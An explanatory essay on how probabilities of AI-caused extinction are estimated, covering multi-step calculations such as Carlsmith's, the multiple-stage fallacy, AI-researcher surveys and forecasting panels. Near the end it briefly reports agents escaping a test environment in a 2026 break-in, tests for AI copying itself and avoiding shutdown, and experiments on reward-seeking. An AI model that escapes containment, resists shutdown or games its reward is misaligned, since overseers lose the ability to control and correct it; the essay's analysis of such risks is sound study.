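Hubinger published no calculation behind his "more than 10%", and Christiano did not claim to have a precise model. In July 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton about his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. Hinton answered, "These numbers are all just gut feelings", and said he knew of no really good way to estimate them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

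Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

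### Past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The estimate depends on which class the insurer chooses, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change it by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

To estimate the risk from AI, people have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far are no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that extending the trend in those deaths would give a very low probability of extinction, but the trend would describe today's AI, not the systems people fear.

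The percentage depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Under a textbook formula, something that has not happened in n past cases has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Someone who counts 20 past technologies as comparable to AI gets 4.5%, someone who counts 100 gets 1%, and someone who counts 1,000 gets 0.1%. We can't tell from history which list is right. The historical record would also contain no extinctions however dangerous those technologies had been, because nobody would have survived to record one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right about past cases.

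### Theory

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture.

Nobody has laws like these for technical progress or for how governments behave. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates tenuous, and even a correct date would not settle whether people would keep control. The earlier model of the research feedback loop also depends on an uncertain input, r, and its results vary enormously across the plausible values. A theory can still narrow down part of the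 question, such as how fast computing power will grow, but none yields a probability of extinction.

### Judgement

That leaves subjective probability, where a person who says 10% is as confident in the event as in drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that judgement still has to draw on past cases or theory, and that a forecaster who gives only a number has merely left out the explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also finds no standard method for calculating these probabilities.

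This part of their argument goes a little too far, because forecasters do have some evidence, including the experiments on reward-seeking and the agent incidents of 2026. But that evidence doesn't determine what probability they should start from. Suppose two people agree that the incidents have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If one began at 1% and the other at 20%, they should now be at 1.5% and 27%, which still differ by a factor of 18.

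People may also take their starting point from other people's numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% when AI researchers answered the same question. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published figures, including polls of experts. People who have never worked out an estimate may do the same, so the popularity of 10% is weak evidence that it is correct.

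### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can make a judgement easier to examine by splitting it into steps. Suppose extinction within a decade requires four things:

1. Somebody builds superintelligence (0.5).
2. It pursues goals that nobody intended (0.5).
3. People fail to stop it (0.5).
4. Everyone dies as a result (0.4).

The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, or 5%. Each number after the first must be the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the steps then need not be independent.

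The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a more worried person raises each number by 0.2, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 21%. If a calmer person lowers each by 0.2, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of step 3 is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, yet differences of that size across all four steps change the answer by a factor of 38.

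The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the same six steps, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

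| Step (by 2070, if the earlier steps happen) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
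| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his total. When he tried low and high values for the steps, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, a change hardly larger than those swings. In November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

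The steps are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Multiplied together, the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps come to 42%, and Carlsmith's come to 21%. For the last three, theirs come to 0.5% and his to 25%. The two sides could therefore skip the question of whether dangerous AI is feasible and argue about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. They also differed on the final step, but Carlsmith saw it as largely a question of ethics and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

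### When splitting makes the answer too low

The superforecasters put the chance of all six steps together at 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for each step. Part of the gap may be an artefact of multiplying medians, because each median can come from a different person and the product need not match anyone's view. But splitting a claim into steps can also lower the estimate by itself.

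In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chances at 75%. Giving him 50% at each of the two remaining stages would have put them at only 25%. Trump won, and Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. The result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The clearer mistake was to keep the later stages at 50%, because a candidate who survives four stages is probably popular enough to survive the rest.

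The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how far AI can surpass human ability, affects all four steps of the earlier example. If it turns out one way, each step has a 90% chance; if it turns out the other way, each has a 10% chance; and the two cases are equally likely. Any one step, considered alone, then has a 50% chance. Multiplying four of these gives 6%, but the true answer is

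0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%

Once the first step has happened, the dangerous case is much more likely, so the probability should rise to 82% for the second step and 89% for the third. A forecaster who leaves both at 50% is not really assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and included two other errors in it. People avoid giving extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make almost anything look unlikely. They also forget other routes to the same outcome. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, finds all three errors in a blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6% for catastrophe from misaligned AI. For example, the stages leave out people deliberately using AI to cause a disaster, a risk the blogger had put at 8%. The blogger had anticipated this kind of criticism, writing that he allowed for the earlier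 stages when estimating each one, and that people just as often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. People do make both mistakes, and the number of steps in a forecast doesn't show which one the forecaster has made.

Carlsmith knew of the problem. He called his product a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for routes he had left out. He also tried a version with three steps (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent.

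Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, whereas in Soares's any one of several failures is enough (*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*). If survival requires three things to go right, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a person treats catastrophe or survival as the outcome that needs explaining.

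### Why nobody can check the result

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. A prediction about extinction can't be checked this way because it concerns a single event, so forecasters can be judged only by their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record would not help, because exaggerating small risks barely affects it.

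They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it unless it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. By one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

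That number depends on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster answered 300 independent questions about one-in-a-million events, probably none of the events would happen. If 1% were the right probability for each event, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable where there are many rare events to ask about, as in insurance. For human extinction, nobody can assemble 300 comparable questions and wait for the answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for that risk.

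### Deciding without a reliable number

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting website Metaculus replies that critics of these numbers also make estimates, but express them in words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and people disagree widely about what such words mean. People also disagree about which numbers count as low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

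Numbers make mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the risk estimate to one in a thousand. But the original estimate already had to include the 1% of futures with an attack, so an attack can raise it by at most a factor of 100, to one in ten thousand. The sceptic must have started too low or reacted too strongly, which nobody could have noticed if the two estimates had been "negligible" and "small".

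Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can know what would raise it. Carlsmith argues more broadly that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast.

A rough range can be enough to settle some of those bets. A safety rule is worth having if the risk is above

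cost of the rule ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion and the rule removes a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs $10 billion, it pays for itself at any risk above 0.1%, so people who say 1% and people who say 20% should both support it. If it costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 10%, and only the people who say 20% should support it.

The single figure used to summarise a range also depends on how it is calculated. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave each step of a calculation a range of possible values and got a best estimate of 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which matches neither case. The average is still the right figure to compare with the threshold, because the person deciding doesn't know which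 case is real.

Raising the assumed loss lowers the threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most strongly here. Some people count all possible future lives as part of the loss from extinction. With a loss that large, even a one-in-a-billion guess would justify almost any sacrifice, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk by intuition.

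## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording and selection change the answer

Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates are two people's judgements, while surveys collect thousands. Journalists often quote survey results as the view of the whole field, but two of the largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, as their greatest worry about AI.

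### A probability and a priority

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey behind the 5% figure. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median answer of 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

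Respondents gave these opinions less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and some now look wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years after the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave a similar answer in July 2025 when AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

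The 3% figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, and disempowerment 1.0%. One answer could count in up to three categories, so the share of people who named at least one of these last three is between 4.0% and 8.4%.

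Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about something else. A group of researchers could all think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of flooding politics with false information. If they all worried more about the false information, AI Impacts' question would produce a median of 5%, and UCL's would produce no mention of existential risk.

AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its survey respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

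The UCL result casts some doubt on how firmly researchers hold the 5%. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who believed it and ranked harms by expected size would probably name extinction first, but few did. Some may have thought the danger too distant to worry about, since most versions of AI Impacts' question set no deadline. Others may have given a number only because someone asked for one. About 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

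O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their question can't establish this, because nobody knows whether the other 97% would have given a probability of 0.1% or 20%. They found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but optimists often fear the worst case too. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

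### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts asked nearly everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes, and then gave each person one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Deadline | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform humans at every task | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
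| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Each of these questions covers outcomes other than extinction, so "a 5% chance of extinction" misstates the result. AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have assigned only a small part of their 5% to everyone dying.

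Loss of control is just one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. The gap is smaller than it looks because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. Mentioning a cause may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

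Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The answer format also mattered. People asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities at several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Anyone who uses the survey to judge whether a catastrophe could come soon is relying on dates that shift by decades with the phrasing.

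Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will build machines better than humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

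The assumption Dietterich disliked does not explain the 5%. Only one of the four questions contained it, and that question had the smallest share of answers at 10% or above. Respondents saw that question before the more direct ones, though, so some may have kept the assumption in mind. AI Impacts also replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

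Dietterich's deeper objection was that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates. Its narrower defence of the survey is that people used to claim nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. That defence is sound, but it doesn't make 5% a good estimate of the risk.

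UCL's question has its own bias. It allows each researcher only one worry, so a danger that all of them ranked second would score zero.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Asking for a percentage may raise the answer. In a test published in 2023, Karger and colleagues asked people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

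As Grace and colleagues note, the people in this test were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers. The test also changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which made the difference. People with no settled view could have inferred from the lightning deaths that a sensible answer is tiny, or from the percentage box that it is a whole number between 0 and 100, so neither median is a very reliable estimate of the risk.

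AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a far smaller number. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be odd if the 5s were meant as "almost zero". Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had more chances to notice such a mistake, yet they gave similar or slightly higher figures. These arguments are reasonable, but running the same test on AI researchers would be more convincing.

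### A share of votes reported as a probability

Researchers can also ask a clear question and then misreport the answer. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. Panellists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

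In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal showed why a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. On average, she expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". A second expert might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. He gives the same answer, although he sees no chance that the whole panel will call it rapid.

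The institute corrected its report within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters because combining the institute's separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress into a single figure requires the probability of each pace, and a share of votes can't be used as that probability.

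Critics also objected that even the slow scenario described considerable progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists had no slower option. The institute answered that "best match" covers slower futures too. That is true, but an expert who expected AI to stall would still be grouped with one who expected household robots.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

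In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. This sounds far worse than AI Impacts' figure of 5%, which has no deadline.

But a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is 10%, roughly 800 times higher. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, which include deception, hacking and weapons design, was 21.5%. An expert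 could have given that figure while expecting some very expensive cyberattacks and no deaths.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have pictured different harms, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Their figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement of the results.

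The 18 risks overlap heavily, so it would also be wrong to combine them as if they were independent. If AI helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it also means their agreement partly reflects deference. They were not a general sample of AI researchers, and many of them work on AI's dangers for a living. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance staff at financial companies, safety experts at government institutes, academics and policymakers.

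### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys don't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, but that counts all 7,595 people who started it. By their own figures, 5,318 people finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and they analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. AI Impacts compares UCL's 4% with its own 15%, which is unfair to UCL because the 15% includes everyone who gave any answer. About 14% reached the last question of the AI Impacts survey, so it is fairer to compare 14% with 5.3%.

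A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer think like those who don't. The trouble starts when opinion affects who replies. Suppose 40% of respondents are worried about a catastrophe, and worried researchers are three times as likely to answer, with 30% of them replying and 10% of everyone else. For every 1,000 respondents, the 400 worried ones represent 1,333 researchers (400 ÷ 0.3) and the 600 others represent 6,000 (600 ÷ 0.1). The true share of worried researchers is then

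1,333 ÷ (1,333 + 6,000) = 18%

which is less than half the share in the survey.

A factor of three is probably too large for AI Impacts' survey. Another reader of the announcement pointed out that response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between groups, such as academic and industry researchers. Correcting for a factor of 1.5 would lower the 40% to 31% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, or raise it to 50% if unworried researchers were.

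Even so, the headline median would change if people who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% were 1.5 times as likely to take part as the rest. They made up 58% of respondents to that question, but their true share would then be 48%, and the median would drop just below 5%. The claim that the median is "at least 5%" is therefore less secure than the claim that it is "a few per cent".

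AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias is small. It offered about $50 to attract people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result.

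This is weaker evidence about sceptics who chose not to take part, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2024 it asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve replied, far too few to measure anything, and two of them objected to the likely effects of such research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she gets too many such emails, and suspected that busy senior researchers would be missing from the survey. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

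Much less is known about who answered UCL's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents and assume some self-selection, which could have biased the results in either direction. They do not report comparing respondents with people who did not respond.

### Who enters the field

Selection also happens before anyone sends a survey invitation. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, five times AI Impacts' usual figure, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one attendee attributed most of the risk to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war.

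People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, and this can create a near-consensus in the field without any new evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers think the risk is high. If 30% of those 200 go into AI safety, and 1% of the other 800, the new field has 60 members who think the risk is high and 8 who don't. That is 88% agreement, though only 20% of the original 1,000 held the view.

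On the other hand, people may enter a field because they have understood an argument that others haven't heard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on how well they know the case for concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at one large conference, and 111 took part. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it.

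Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

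Field's survey included a small experiment in which participants rated the same statements before and after reading a short passage, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, although less than five minutes' reading is a weak test.

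The answers also depended on how Field phrased the statements. Of the 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A journalist could give readers opposite impressions of the group by quoting one figure or the other.

Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether studying AI safety raises people's estimates or people with high estimates are more likely to enter the field. The specialists' 25% would deserve more weight if newcomers raised their estimates after a few years of study, and sceptics who were paid to study the arguments raised theirs too. It would deserve less if newcomers arrived with high estimates and kept them.

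## Forecasting panels: their estimates and their record

Forecasting panels involve fewer people than surveys and take much longer. A survey respondent may spend a minute on the chance of human extinction, while panel participants work on the questions for weeks or months, write out their reasons and read one another's. The organisers later score the forecasts whose outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute has run three projects that asked both specialists and superforecasters about an AI catastrophe.

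### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and put 172 questions to 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute classes 80 of them as superforecasters and 89 as experts. The participants forecast and debated in four stages. Their questions ranged from AI test scores a couple of years away to human extinction by 2100.

The organisers could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what others would forecast. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This supports the low figures a little, but someone can predict a group's views well and still be wrong about the world, and people with typical views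 can guess other people's more easily.

The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, the medians for extinction through nuclear war were 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters. The two gaps are nearly equal as ratios, since the experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 7.9 times for AI. People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so much of the disagreement about AI may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general rather than from anything specialists know about AI.

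About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, against 19%). If the experts who stayed were those most preoccupied with the subject, their median estimate is probably higher than that of all the experts originally recruited.

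Months of debate changed very few minds, even among the most active participants. Some who later commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. He described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If these accounts are right, the tournament was a poor test of whether the arguments could persuade anyone, because many participants hardly engaged with them.

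### Why the two sides stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people in much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the result. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended these specialists. All 22 spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median specialist 31.

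At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried specialist gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The question covered extinction and the collapse of civilisation, so an AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not have counted.

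Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI is possible, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 and the worried group giving 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards: how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

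The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many sceptics found their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened when a more intelligent species, humans, reached new continents and large mammals died out on most of them. This is the reference class problem again, and discussion did not settle which comparison to use. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

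Readers of the report disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one is probably no exception if it barely changed good forecasters' minds. The reply has some force, but those forecasters earned their reputations on short-range questions, where past trends may be a better guide than they are here.

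The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

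Anyone who starts as low as the sceptics did has little room to move on a finding they half expect. If a catastrophe has a 0.12% chance and the finding has a one-in-five chance, the probability of catastrophe after the finding can be at most

0.12% ÷ 0.2 = 0.6%

To move from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, a sceptic would need to see something they had given a chance of 0.6% or less beforehand. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would count, while the worried group wanted to see how alignment research turned out. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a partial demonstration, since the agents escaped their test environment but OpenAI stopped them.

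### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the questions of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to superforecasters and members of the public as well as AI experts, roughly every month. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
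|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by 12.5 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

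The survey wave closed before the Hugging Face break-in, the September warnings and METR's study of Anthropic, so its figures don't reflect the experts' reactions to any of them.

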